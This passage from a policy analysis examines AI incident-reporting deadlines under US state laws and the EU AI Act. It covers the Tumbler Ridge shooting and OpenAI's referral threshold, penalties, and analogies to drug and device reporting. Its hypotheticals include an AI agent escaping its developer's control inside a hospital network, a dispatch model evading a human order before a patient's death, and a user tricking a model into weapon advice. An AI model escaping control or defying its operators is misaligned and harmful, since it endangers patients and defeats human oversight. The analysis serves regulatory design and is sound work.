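| Right to sue in federal court | Near certainty, or sometimes a substantial risk | Soon, with no fixed period |
| Workplace safety | Reasonable expectation | Before ordinary enforcement could remove the danger |
| Mine safety | Reasonable expectation | Before the mine could fix the condition |
| Hazardous waste | Present risk | The threat must exist now; the harm may come years later |
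| Health records | Good-faith belief in a serious threat | Undefined |

The definitions differ partly because a finding of imminent danger has different consequences under each law. A mine inspector who finds one can order the miners out at once, which is expensive if the inspector is wrong. A clean-up order can also cost a lot, but a court has months to consider the evidence first. The consequence is much smaller under the AI laws, since the developer only has to tell an authority what it knows. It would be odd to require more proof for reporting a danger than for closing a mine, so the "certainly impending" standard is a poor fit for AI incident reporting.

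Courts could borrow the test in the workplace definition, which treats harm as imminent if it would occur before the slower, ordinary procedure could prevent it. An AI danger would then be imminent if someone might be hurt before an authority could act on a report filed by the default deadline. Suppose a fault has injured one person and is likely to injure another in about ten days. In California, the ordinary report could arrive five days after the second injury, so the 24-hour deadline should apply. In New York, the ordinary report would arrive a week before the second injury, so there would be less need for a faster one. "Imminent" would therefore cover different dangers in the two states, but authorities in both would be warned in time.

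### Three incidents under a strict and a loose reading

Under a strict reading, danger is imminent only if someone will probably die or be seriously injured within days unless somebody intervenes. A loose reading covers any real threat that exists now, even if the harm is unlikely or months away. Nobody has been hurt yet in the three invented incidents below, so the enacted state laws would exclude them unless a model's deception made them reportable. To isolate the effect of the word "imminent", we assume that legislators have widened the definition of a critical safety incident to include all three but kept the deadlines.

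A developer finds that somebody has copied a model's weights, but doesn't know who did it or why. On a strict reading of "imminent danger", the default deadline applies because the developer can't name a probable victim or a date. On a loose reading, the developer has 24 hours to report because the thief can already run the model without safeguards. Under the reasonable-expectation test from workplace law, the answer would depend on what the model can do. A model that can plan attacks on power grids should count as a more immediate danger than one that mostly writes advertisements.

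**Help towards a biological weapon.** A user has tricked a model into giving expert advice on making a pathogen more dangerous. Turning the advice into a weapon could take months, and most people who tried would fail, so on a strict reading the danger is not imminent. But if there were a 1% chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people, the expected toll would be ten deaths, far worse than a near-certain injury to one person. The strict reading ignores that difference because it is based only on how likely the harm is and how soon it would come. It also relies on facts that the developer doesn't have. The police could find out whether the user owns a laboratory or has already ordered materials, but only after the developer had told them about the user.

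**An agent in a hospital's network.** Suppose an AI agent has escaped its developer's control and is active on a hospital's computers. If it can reach the infusion pumps or the emergency department's records, the deadline is 24 hours under both readings. If it seems to be copying old invoices, the default deadline applies under the strict reading. Under the loose reading, the deadline is still 24 hours, because the developer has already misjudged the agent's behavior once, and an agent with access to the billing system may have access to the pumps two days later.

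| Incident | Deadline on a strict reading | Deadline on a loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, no known plan | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 24 hours |
| Serious help towards a biological weapon | The same, unless the user is known to be close to an attack | 24 hours |
| Agent active in a hospital's network | 24 hours if it can disrupt care; otherwise the same as for stolen weights | 24 hours |

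The choice of reading matters most in California, which has the longest default deadline. In all three states, it also determines whether the police hear from the developer directly or have to wait for another agency to pass on the report.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, shows what can happen when a company applies a strict threshold. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

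OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether to ban it and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that would have justified a referral. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Israel National News, that the user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. Some employees wanted to alert the Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it.

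The threshold came from OpenAI's own policy. No law required OpenAI to report the account by any deadline, or at all. California's SB 53 was still a bill in June 2025, and even the enacted law would not have covered the case, because a user's plan to shoot people is not one of its four kinds of critical safety incident. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, contrasts OpenAI's discretion with banks' legal duty to flag transactions linked to money laundering.

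1News (2026) reported after the shooting that OpenAI described its threshold as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary's letter refers to imminent *planning*, which is narrower. Someone can be dangerous without telling a chatbot when and where they intend to attack, so a reviewer who looks for a plan will miss people that a reviewer who looks for risk might catch.

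The reviewers were arguably right about timing. The attack came about eight months after the ban, and few people in June 2025 would have called it imminent. A strict threshold can therefore fail even when a company applies it correctly. The loose environmental standard, which requires a present threat but allows the harm to come later, fits the case much better.

It is less clear that a referral would have prevented the shooting. According to the same press account, police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms from it. A warning from OpenAI would have added to what they knew and might have prompted another visit, but nobody can say how likely that visit would have been to stop her.

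### The reaction and OpenAI's new threshold

Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting two weeks after the shooting. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. Bond (2026) reported for NPR, in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, that people who had been at the school filed thirty complaints against Altman and OpenAI in September. British Columbia and the local school board sued later that month. No court has applied the duty at the centre of their case to an AI company, according to Sharma (2026) in *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

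On 7 December, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the suits. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), it argued that it does not have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times. Under California's statute on therapists, the threat must be serious and the therapist must be reasonably able to identify the victim, but the violence need not be imminent. Both requirements are easier to judge than when the violence would happen.

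OpenAI still uses the words "imminent and credible" but reads them more loosely. *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) allows a referral even if the user never mentions a target, means or time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. An earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most*, said the company "may" refer imminent threats to the police, and the newer one says that it does. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return, since the shooter had opened a second account that OpenAI found only after her name became public.

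O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. She also wrote that the company had begun revising its criteria with outside experts "several months" before her letter, so at least part of that work probably preceded the shooting. There is no sign that OpenAI applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. A company that loosens its threshold needs to do this, or the change will protect people only from threats the company discovers later.

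Under the Canadian government's proposed Bill C-34, which was before a parliamentary committee in early December, a new commission would issue guidelines on when online services should notify the national police. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* describes the test as content that may signal that a person will cause death or serious harm, and does not mention imminence. Companies would also have to disclose any protocol they have for alerting the police and how often they use it, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*. Neither measure would require companies to report by a set time. British Columbia's ministers had asked for "clear reporting thresholds", according to a Government of British Columbia statement.

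### How loose the threshold should be

The argument for a loose threshold is that people can die if a warning is missed, while an unnecessary warning usually takes up a few hours of police time. People planning violence don't always give a date, and the threats that include one are the easy ones to classify. For example, a Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend "by the end of this month" and described waiting for her outside her gym, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. OpenAI reported him and the police arrested him. Even the strictest threshold would have covered this threat, so the case is little evidence of whether a looser one would help.

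One argument for a strict threshold is that reports to the police can hurt people who meant no harm. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that referring users too often could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced, as quoted in Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by a law firm critical of the company. An opinion piece, Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, warns that users will censor themselves if the police may read their chats. This self-censorship could also make people only appear safer, if those with violent thoughts stop mentioning them to a system that might have steered them towards help.

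A mistaken referral can lead to jail as well as distress. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that police in Brazil arrested a farmer after OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI. They accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son, and he spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that investigators received only the farmer's side of the conversation. OpenAI had to decide whether to refer him without knowing if doing so would save a child or jail an innocent man.

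The problem is worse when a service has many users and few of them are dangerous. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 500 are planning an attack. With a strict threshold, the company refers 150 of the attackers and 500 harmless people to the police. With a loose one, it refers 400 attackers and 25,000 harmless people, which is 98 more false alarms for each additional attacker. Many people would accept that many false alarms to stop a school shooting, but police who find nothing in 98% of cases may stop taking the referrals seriously.

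These figures are invented. OpenAI's actual numbers suggest that its looser policy has not overwhelmed anyone with referrals so far. Rijo reports that the company made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, or more than two a day. OpenAI did not give an exact total or say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests, or how the quarter compared with earlier ones. Its first safety report, due in early 2027, may fill some of these gaps, but the company has not promised to include error rates.

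Most of the arguments for a strict reading apply much less to the 24-hour tier in the state laws. A chatbot company has to pick a few dangerous people out of hundreds of millions, whereas a developer deciding between 24 hours and fifteen days already has a reportable incident. Such incidents will be few, so a loose reading can't overwhelm the police. The report will usually concern a model or a theft, and it needn't accuse any particular user. The developer also has to report the incident either way, so a false alarm only means that an authority learns of it sooner than necessary.

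The biological weapon case is the exception, because the developer would be giving the police a name. Even there, a loose reading of "imminent" seems right for the deadline, given how many people could die. Limiting what the first report contains and what the police may do with it addresses the privacy concern better than waiting two weeks to send it.

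## Who decides which deadline applies

A developer's own staff will be the first to apply the definition of "imminent", however a legislature words it. The AI laws described so far all rely on this self-classification. When a signal reaches the company, such as an automated alert, a customer's complaint or a newspaper article, its staff decide whether the event is reportable and, if so, which tier it fits. The authority gets a timely warning only if the company notices the signal and makes both decisions correctly.

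Modest error rates at each step compound. Suppose 100 incidents belong in a 24-hour tier, and companies get each of the three steps right 80% of the time. They notice 80 incidents, recognise 64 as reportable and put 51 in the right tier. The authority hears about 13 too late and never hears about the other 36. It might find the 13 misclassified incidents by checking the reports it receives, but this would not reveal the 36 unreported ones.

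Even late reports would be hard to spot. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the state's reporting form must include the date of the incident, but not the date the developer discovered it. The fifteen-day deadline runs from discovery, so an official can't tell from the form whether it arrived on time. The form also doesn't have to include whether the developer considered the danger imminent. New York and Illinois prescribe the same contents. The agencies could easily add both questions.

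The laws also don't specify who inside the company should decide. Large developers in California must publish a safety framework describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but the framework need not name a decision-maker or set a time limit for the decision. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to keep the description vague. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the developer's technical, legal and security teams usually lead the response to an incident, so the people choosing the tier may also be trying to stop the harm. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it was still "improving and iterating on" its protocols for AI safety incidents.

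### What starts the clock

California's fifteen-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident. Discovery could mean the day an engineer sees the relevant logs, or the day someone concludes that they show an incident the law covers. The second reading would give a company that reviews incidents slowly a later deadline.

The Illinois General Assembly's text closes this gap by starting the 72 hours when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. An outsider can later judge whether the facts were sufficient, whatever the company believed at the time. New York uses the same test but adds a second starting point, a "determination" that an incident has occurred, and joins the two with "or". The more sensible reading is that a developer must meet whichever deadline expires first, because developers who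 could choose would always choose the later one.

All three states keep the word "discovers" for the 24-hour rule. In New York and Illinois, a reasonable belief is enough to start the clock for an ordinary report, but the clock for an urgent warning may start only with something closer to knowledge. It would make more sense for the urgent warning to have the lower threshold, as in the EU AI Act, which requires an immediate report on suspicion alone if somebody has died.

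An invented case shows how much the wording matters. One company develops a frontier model and an emergency-dispatch system that runs on it, a use that the AI Act lists as high-risk. It sells the system in France and the United States. Everything below happens at 9 a.m. in June 2028, when all the laws apply:

- **Monday 5 June:** The ambulance service in Lyon tells the company that an ambulance arrived late and a patient died. It blames a network fault.
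- **Wednesday 7 June:** Logs show that a dispatcher ordered the model to send the ambulance and the model evaded the order.
- **Monday 12 June:** The company's incident committee formally concludes that a loss of control caused the death.
- **Thursday 15 June:** Engineers find that the model is also evading orders in Chicago, where the system is still running.

None of the state definitions requires the harm to occur in that state, so the death in Lyon counts in all three.

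| Rule | What starts the clock | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Suspecting a link (7 June); outer limit runs from learning of the death (5 June) | Immediately on 7 June; 15 June at the latest |
| EU code of practice | Learning of the model's involvement (5 or 7 June) | 15 or 17 June |
| Illinois, default | Facts that support a reasonable belief (7 June) | 10 June |
| New York, default | The same facts, or the committee's determination (12 June) | 10 June; 15 June on the lenient reading |
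| California, default | Discovering the incident (7 or 12 June) | 22 or 27 June |
| 24-hour rule in all three states | Discovering the imminent danger (15 June) | 16 June |

The due dates for reports on one death range from 7 June to 27 June. In New York, a three-day deadline shifts by five days depending on which event it is counted from, so legislators who want fast reports should care about the trigger at least as much as the length of the deadline. The urgent warning is due six days later than the ordinary report to Illinois because nobody recognised the continuing danger until 15 June. The discovery in Chicago does not change any deadline in the EU.

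None of these provisions specifies whose knowledge counts. If an automated monitor flags a possible loss of control at 2 a.m. on Saturday and nobody opens the alert until 9 a.m. on Monday, 55 hours have passed. Counting from Monday would reward companies for leaving alerts unmonitored at weekends, while counting from Saturday would treat every alert as knowledge, although most may be false. A fair rule would count from when a competent employee should have read the alert. The reasonable-belief test comes close to this if courts apply it to what the company could easily have learned.

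A reporting deadline may never start to run if nobody can tell whose AI agent caused the harm. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends more reliable ways of attributing agents to their developers. Without them, a hospital could trace an intrusion to an AI agent while the agent's developer remained unaware that it had anything to report.

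### When the facts get worse

An upgrade also raises the question of whether the shorter deadline runs from first awareness of the incident or from discovery of the new fact.

Under the American state laws, the 24-hour deadline runs from the new fact. This isn't explicit in the texts, but no other starting point makes much sense.

The laws are less clear about danger that ends quickly. Suppose a developer discovers at noon that a model is endangering patients and shuts it down at six. At eleven the next morning, the developer might argue that it has nothing to disclose because the incident no longer poses an imminent risk. The better reading is that the duty arose at noon, since the laws make no exception for danger that has passed. Hospitals may still need to find patients the model already harmed.

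The state laws don't require developers to update their reports, either. A developer that learns more after its initial report "may" file an amended one. If it reports an injury on day two and the victim dies on day six, it doesn't have to tell the agency about the death, and officials could go on treating the incident as minor.

Under the European Commission's text of Article 73, as in the earlier hospital triage example, the ten days for a death could run from either the original injury or the death. The injury's own fifteen-day limit keeps running in either case. If the company learns of the injury on day 0, the possible deadlines are:

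| Company learns of the death on | Ten days counted from the injury | Ten days counted from the death, with the fifteen-day limit still running |
|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | Day 10 | Day 13 |
| Day 7 | Day 10 | Day 15 |
| Day 12 | Day 10, which has already passed | Day 15 |

Counting from the injury can produce a deadline that the company has already missed when it learns of the death. Counting from when the company learns of the death avoids this, but the upgrade then shortens the deadline only if the company learns of the death within the first five days. For an upgrade to the two-day tier, it must learn of the new fact within the first thirteen days. Counting from when the company learns the new fact seems the better rule, because a company can always comply with it. The Commission could settle this with one sentence in its final guidance.

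A downgrade is simpler in practice, although the texts don't mention it. If a company learns on the first day that a supposed death was a case of mistaken identity, the ten-day limit doesn't apply. A company that has already filed can correct its report.

### What a late report costs

A company deciding whether to report on time can compare the cost of early disclosure with the expected penalty for lateness. The cost, D, includes lawyers' and engineers' time, bad publicity and any extra exposure to lawsuits. The expected penalty is d × F, where d is the chance that the authorities find out and obtain a fine, and F is the size of the fine. If money is all that matters to the company, it reports on time only when d is greater than D/F.

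New York and Illinois both set maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while California's maximum is $1 million for every violation. A first offence in all three states could therefore cost $3 million, and a repeat offence $7 million. The EU's ceiling for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. However, the Commission must first find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The table shows how likely a maximum fine would have to be for reporting on time to save such a company money.

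| Cost of early disclosure | California ($1m) | Three states, first violation ($3m) | Three states, later violation ($7m) | EU general-purpose models ($600m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 20% | 7% | 3% | 0.03% |
| $1 million | 100% | 33% | 14% | 0.2% |
| $5 million | Never pays | Never pays | 71% | 0.8% |
| $50 million | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays | 8% |

If early disclosure would lose the company a $5 million contract, California's fine can't deter it from waiting, even if the state is certain to find out. The EU's maximum fine could deter it even if the chance of detection were below 1%. But fines will usually be smaller than the maximum. If the EU fined the company 1% of the maximum, or $6 million, the chance of detection would have to be 83% to deter it.

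The state fines apply only to large frontier developers, so F is zero for a smaller one that reports late. The penalty is less clear for high-risk systems in the EU. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* gives a ceiling of €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of providers' duties under Article 16. Article 16 doesn't list incident reporting separately, but it requires a quality management system that includes reporting procedures. An authority could probably punish a late report as a failure of that system, or use penalties set by national law.

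State fines also do little to discourage a company that is already late in reporting an incident from waiting longer. In Illinois, a large developer that fails to file its annual disclosure statement can owe $1,000 for each day of delay. A late incident report carries no daily fine, only a maximum that is the same whether the report is an hour or a month late. Courts must consider the severity of the violation, which should help, but the company still can't calculate how much each further day could add to its fine.

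A company that has missed the deadline may expect to lose less money by staying silent than by reporting late. Suppose filing now carries a 50% chance of a $1 million fine, because the report draws attention to the delay, while staying silent carries a 10% chance of the same fine. Filing raises the expected fine from $100,000 to $500,000, on top of the cost of disclosure. To encourage companies to report even after a missed deadline, the law should make the penalty for concealment much larger than the penalty for lateness.

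Choosing the wrong tier is harder to detect than failing to report. Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance that somebody will die within days, but files an ordinary report instead of calling the police. If the death occurs, investigators will almost certainly discover the mistake. If it doesn't, the chance of discovery is perhaps 5%. The overall chance of discovery is then 14.5%, and the expected fine in California is at most $145,000. The threat of a lawsuit may matter more. If the victim's family could win $20 million, a 10% chance of the death adds $2 million to the expected cost of not calling the police. But this threat deters developers only where victims can trace the harm to the company, which may be impossible after a theft of model weights.

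Legal protection for reports could also change the calculation, without raising fines. GovAI recommends pilot schemes for "safe harbor arrangements" that would encourage candid, early reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from legal liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. In the $5 million disclosure example, if $4 million came from the report's use in court, a safe harbour would cut D to $1 million. A one-in-three chance of being fined in all three states would then be enough. Because victims might lose evidence they need, the protection should cover the report but leave the underlying misconduct open to claims. IAPS also suggests that developers joining a voluntary scheme could pay a bond in advance and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith, so that they risk losing money they have already paid instead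 of facing an uncertain fine.

### Reporting everything as urgent

A cautious company may make the opposite mistake and use the shortest tier for everything. None of the three state laws penalises a needless urgent warning made in good faith. If a call to the police costs $5,000 and wrongly failing to call carries a 20% chance of a $1 million fine, the company saves money on average by calling whenever the danger has more than a 2.5% chance of being imminent. At that threshold, 39 out of 40 calls would be unnecessary. A maximum fine of $100 million would lower the threshold to one in 4,000. Heavier penalties for missing the shortest deadline therefore lead to fewer late warnings but more unnecessary ones.

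This is a small problem under the state laws, which cover few companies and few incidents. Article 73 will apply to far more companies, including small ones without a lawyer who specialises in the AI Act. If they report every injury within two days to be safe, officials will no longer be able to use the deadline to decide which reports to open first, and will have to sort the incidents themselves.

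### Leaving the decision with the company

The best argument for self-classification is that the company has the facts first. It can read the logs and question its engineers before the authority knows that anything has happened. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as trusting frontier companies because they hold much of the technical expertise, while giving public bodies the power to verify what they say. The report includes the triage of information about AI incidents among the early design choices that will shape how California manages risks for years. One of its authors now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which will have to make some of those choices.

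It is difficult to verify a company's decision that it has nothing to report. GovAI points out that the public learned of recent AI incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. A company can also make an honest mistake in its own favour. Its engineers may wrongly believe they have contained a model, and nobody outside the company knows enough to disagree.

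### Criteria that need no judgement

A legislature could reduce the company's discretion by basing tiers on facts that two people would describe the same way. The Frontier Model Forum wants definitions specific enough for companies to apply consistently, tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm. It warns that companies will interpret vague definitions differently, which makes their reports hard to compare. The EU faces a similar problem. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies the difficulty of assessing the threshold for serious incidents uniformly as a key issue, particularly for high-risk systems.

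Under a simple test, the 24-hour deadline might apply if someone has died or gone to hospital, and the same version of the model is either still running anywhere or outside the developer's control. The hypothetical office lifts that injured two passengers would meet both conditions. The hypothetical dispatch system would meet only the first, because its operators switched it off after one death. An auditor could check both conditions a year later.

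The main objection to fixed criteria is that they miss unfamiliar dangers. Under the test above, the default deadline would apply to a model that had hurt nobody but was about to open a dam. Companies could also try to get around the test, for example by changing a model slightly and calling it a new version. The Forum suggests that the companies who must report should help write the definitions. This would make the criteria more practical, but it would also give those companies a chance to narrow them.

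Arnold and Llerena identify a deeper problem with the present criteria. A developer often can't tell whether its model used deception, or whether an incident shows an increased risk, without the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. They think incident reporting should produce this information, and that a law should not require companies to have it before they report. They would have companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk, such as unexpected events and security failures, and let an agency refine the list by regulation.

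Arnold and Llerena want a broader duty than the Forum does, but their objection to contested legal terms supports the Forum's case for precision. A rule could be both broad and precise. For example, "any unauthorised copy of the weights" covers more incidents than the current state definition and is easier to apply. In most cases, factual tests like this seem better for choosing a tier than the terms "imminent" or "irreversible", provided that a general clause covers dangers the tests omit.

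### A presumption of the shorter deadline

Another option is to apply the shorter deadline whenever the company is unsure which deadline applies. Similarly, the EU's medical device regulation requires a manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable to report it anyway, within the normal time limit. The AI Act reuses much of that regulation's reporting article but not this rule, and none of the American state laws has an equivalent.

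The case for a presumption is that failing to call when danger is imminent can do far more harm than calling needlessly. Suppose a needless call costs the company and the police a combined $10,000, while a call made when danger is imminent has a 30% chance of preventing $10 million of harm. Calling is then worthwhile if the chance of imminent danger is more than about one in 300. Few companies would voluntarily call at odds that low, because they bear much of the cost of the call and little of the harm.

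If the shorter deadline applied whenever a company was in doubt, almost no incidents would fall in the default tier, because a company is nearly always in some doubt on the first day. A narrower presumption would avoid this by applying the shorter deadline unless the company could record a specific fact that ruled out further harm, such as having shut down every copy of the system. The company would need evidence to claim the extra time, and the authority could ask to see it.

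### Letting the authority decide

The company could also send a minimal notice and let the authority set the deadline for a full report. Officials have no commercial interest in delay, and they may see a pattern that no single company can. If two developers each reported one odd failure in a hospital, both might choose the default tier, but an official who had both notices would suspect a common cause and want details that evening.

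Under Arnold and Llerena's idea of a simple notice first, officials could ask for the fuller report at any time, which would in effect let the agency shorten the deadline. Arnold and Llerena would also give agencies investigative powers, since officials often can't know which details they need until something serious has happened.

This moves the judgement about urgency to the authority but leaves the company to decide whether the event requires a notice. In the earlier example of 100 urgent incidents, the authority could correct the 13 that companies put in the wrong tier, but it would not learn of the 36 they never reported. The authority would also need someone on duty at all hours to read the notices. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one desk around the clock takes at least four or five full-time people, even if only one notice arrives each week. An emergency agency could share its existing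 duty officers, though they would need an AI specialist on call.

Having authorities classify incidents looks best for the small class of frontier developers, because they will file few notices and officials can get to know the companies. It would be much harder under Article 73, because authorities in 27 countries might classify the same incident differently.

### Checks from outside the decision

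All these methods work better if someone else might reveal a mistake. If three people outside the decision know about an incident and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that the authority hears of it is 27%. With ten people, the chance is 65%. In the California column of the penalty table, three such people would be enough to make reporting on time the less expensive choice when early disclosure costs $200,000, assuming that detection always led to the maximum fine.

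Auditors can examine decisions that companies never reported to an authority. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, but the audit covers the safety framework and transparency duties, not the section on incident reporting. The auditor can check whether the company followed its published process for identifying incidents, but that may not reveal whether it chose the right tier. Illinois doesn't clearly require audits of incident reporting, yet it will accept a federal reporting standard only if that standard requires such audits and they are at least equivalent to the state's own. Audits come too late to help with the incident itself. They are valuable because they make companies expect scrutiny, and for that the auditor needs a dated record of each incident that the company decided not to report or not to treat as urgent. GovAI recommends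 that laws specify which data developers must preserve, which would support such a record.

Deployers and victims often see the harm before the developer does. Hugging Face, for example, announced its breach five days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause. Wei and Heim count users, victims and others with knowledge of an incident as possible reporters. But these people can rarely see inside the model, so they may blame AI for an ordinary software fault or miss its role. A deployer may also keep quiet because it used the system carelessly. All three states must let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but their agencies must review only developers' reports and "may" review the public's. Requiring officials to read any public report that alleges a continuing danger to life would add little work and make public reporting more useful.

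Employees are better placed to know that a company has misjudged an incident. California and Illinois protect staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Missing a 24-hour deadline breaks the law, so these staff are protected if they report it. The provisions may not protect an engineer on another team who sees the logs, and New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

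The protected channels are also slow for an emergency. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal process, but it only has to update the employee once a month, and by then even California's default deadline may have passed. If an employee wants to warn someone outside the company before the 24 hours are up, SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but doesn't list the local police or the Office of Emergency Services, which are the bodies the company itself would report to. California's general whistleblower law may cover a call to them about a violation, but the company may not have violated the law until the deadline passes.

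## How tiered deadlines have worked in medicine, workplaces and nuclear power

Companies have classified their own incidents under older safety laws for decades, and in some industries researchers have been able to check those classifications independently. Drug companies send regulators far too many urgent reports. Employers in Michigan left out more than half of the serious injuries they had to report. Medical device manufacturers file most of their reports on time, but the late ones are usually months late. These failures seem to depend much more on what the company has to judge, and whether anyone checks, than on the length of the deadline.

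### Drug trials

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *IND safety reporting* (an IND is an investigational new drug), a company testing a new drug on people in the United States has 15 calendar days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and every doctor running its trials of the drug about any reaction that is serious, unexpected and suspected, meaning that some evidence points to the drug as the cause. If the reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the company must "also" notify the FDA within seven days. The shorter deadline adds to the longer one instead of replacing it, as in the natural reading of California's AI law.

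"Life-threatening" means the patient was at immediate risk of death. A mild allergic reaction doesn't qualify just because a stronger one could have killed the patient. The seven-day tier is based mostly on severity, since the immediate danger is to one patient whom doctors are probably already treating. But a fatal reaction may also mean that other people taking the drug are at risk.

A reaction counts as serious or life-threatening if either the company or the trial's doctors think so, which favours the shorter deadline when they disagree. The company is also responsible for assessing whether the evidence points to the drug, which is much harder than judging severity.

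The 15-day deadline runs from when the company determines that an event is reportable, but the seven-day deadline runs from when it first receives the information. Suppose a company hears of a patient's death on 1 March and concludes on 12 March that the drug may have caused it. Its full report is due by 27 March, but on a literal reading the seven-day deadline passed on 8 March. A cautious company will therefore notify the FDA of a death before it has a firm opinion about the cause.

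In 2010, the FDA clarified how companies should assess causation, partly to reduce the number of uninformative reports, but this didn't work. FDA officials audited 160 randomly chosen expedited reports from 2015 and found that 86% were uninformative or didn't meet the criteria, according to Mezher (2016), in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*. Only 38 met all three criteria, and only 22 of those were informative. The other 16 described "anticipated" events, meaning events that were likely to happen to some of these patients even without the drug.

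The FDA office that reviews cancer drugs received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year between 2006 and 2014, or 48 a day. If the audit's proportions held in those years, about seven of those 48 were worth reading. The number of reports rose slightly after the 2010 rule. Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events* quotes Meredith Chuk, an FDA medical officer, as saying that the volume made valid safety signals "much more difficult to detect".

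The FDA officials blamed differences between countries' rules, the risk of legal liability, and unclear thresholds for deciding when a pattern across many patients is reportable. All three problems apply to AI developers. A developer that has to satisfy the EU and three American states may well send all of them whatever the broadest rule requires. The drug regulation makes reporting less risky by stating that a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm. None of the AI deadlines described earlier includes such a plain assurance, although one would help a company that has to report a widespread infringement.

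A longer deadline probably wouldn't have improved these reports much. If a patient in a cancer trial has a heart attack, another two weeks of investigation may not reveal whether the drug caused it. The company needs to compare how often heart attacks occur in patients who take the drug and in those who don't, which can take months. In the delay model, investigating a single case resolves the doubt very slowly, so waiting gains little.

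The regulation therefore also requires companies to report a clinically important increase in the rate of a known serious reaction. Gomez and colleagues similarly propose reporting abnormal changes in the rate of harm among chatbot users in crisis. Detecting such changes is difficult even in medicine. To compare the groups in a trial, a company may have to reveal which patients received the drug, which could bias the rest of the trial. Fifteen years after the rule was issued, FDA (2025) changed its recommended methods to reduce the need for this.

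### Medical devices

The American rules for medical devices are closer to the state AI laws, because danger rather than severity shortens the deadline. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction, but five working days if the event requires remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. A manufacturer would therefore have less time to report a malfunction that has hurt nobody, if the same part is about to fail in thousands of other devices, than to report a death from a fault it has already fixed everywhere.

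The five days start when the manufacturer becomes aware that action is necessary. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit*, this awareness can come from any information, including an analysis of trends. A series of small faults can therefore trigger the deadline even if no single one would.

The manufacturer classifies its own events, but the FDA can overrule it in advance. If the agency requests five-day reports in writing, the manufacturer must file one for every later event of the same kind involving substantially similar devices, for as long as the request specifies. This is a workable way to let the authority decide, because officials don't have to sort each incident as it arrives and can shorten the deadline for one type of fault after early reports worry them. An AI agency with this power could demand 24-hour reports of every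 escape from a test environment for the next six months.

In 2025, The BMJ published the largest study of whether manufacturers meet their reporting deadlines. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes the study of 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. The researchers compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of each event with the date the FDA received the report. Manufacturers filed 71% of reports within 30 days, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates.

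The press release says that manufacturers failed to submit more than 1.2 million reports by the deadline, but that figure seems to include the 685,094 reports with unusable dates. 600,497 reports are known to be late. Among the reports with usable dates, 84% were on time.

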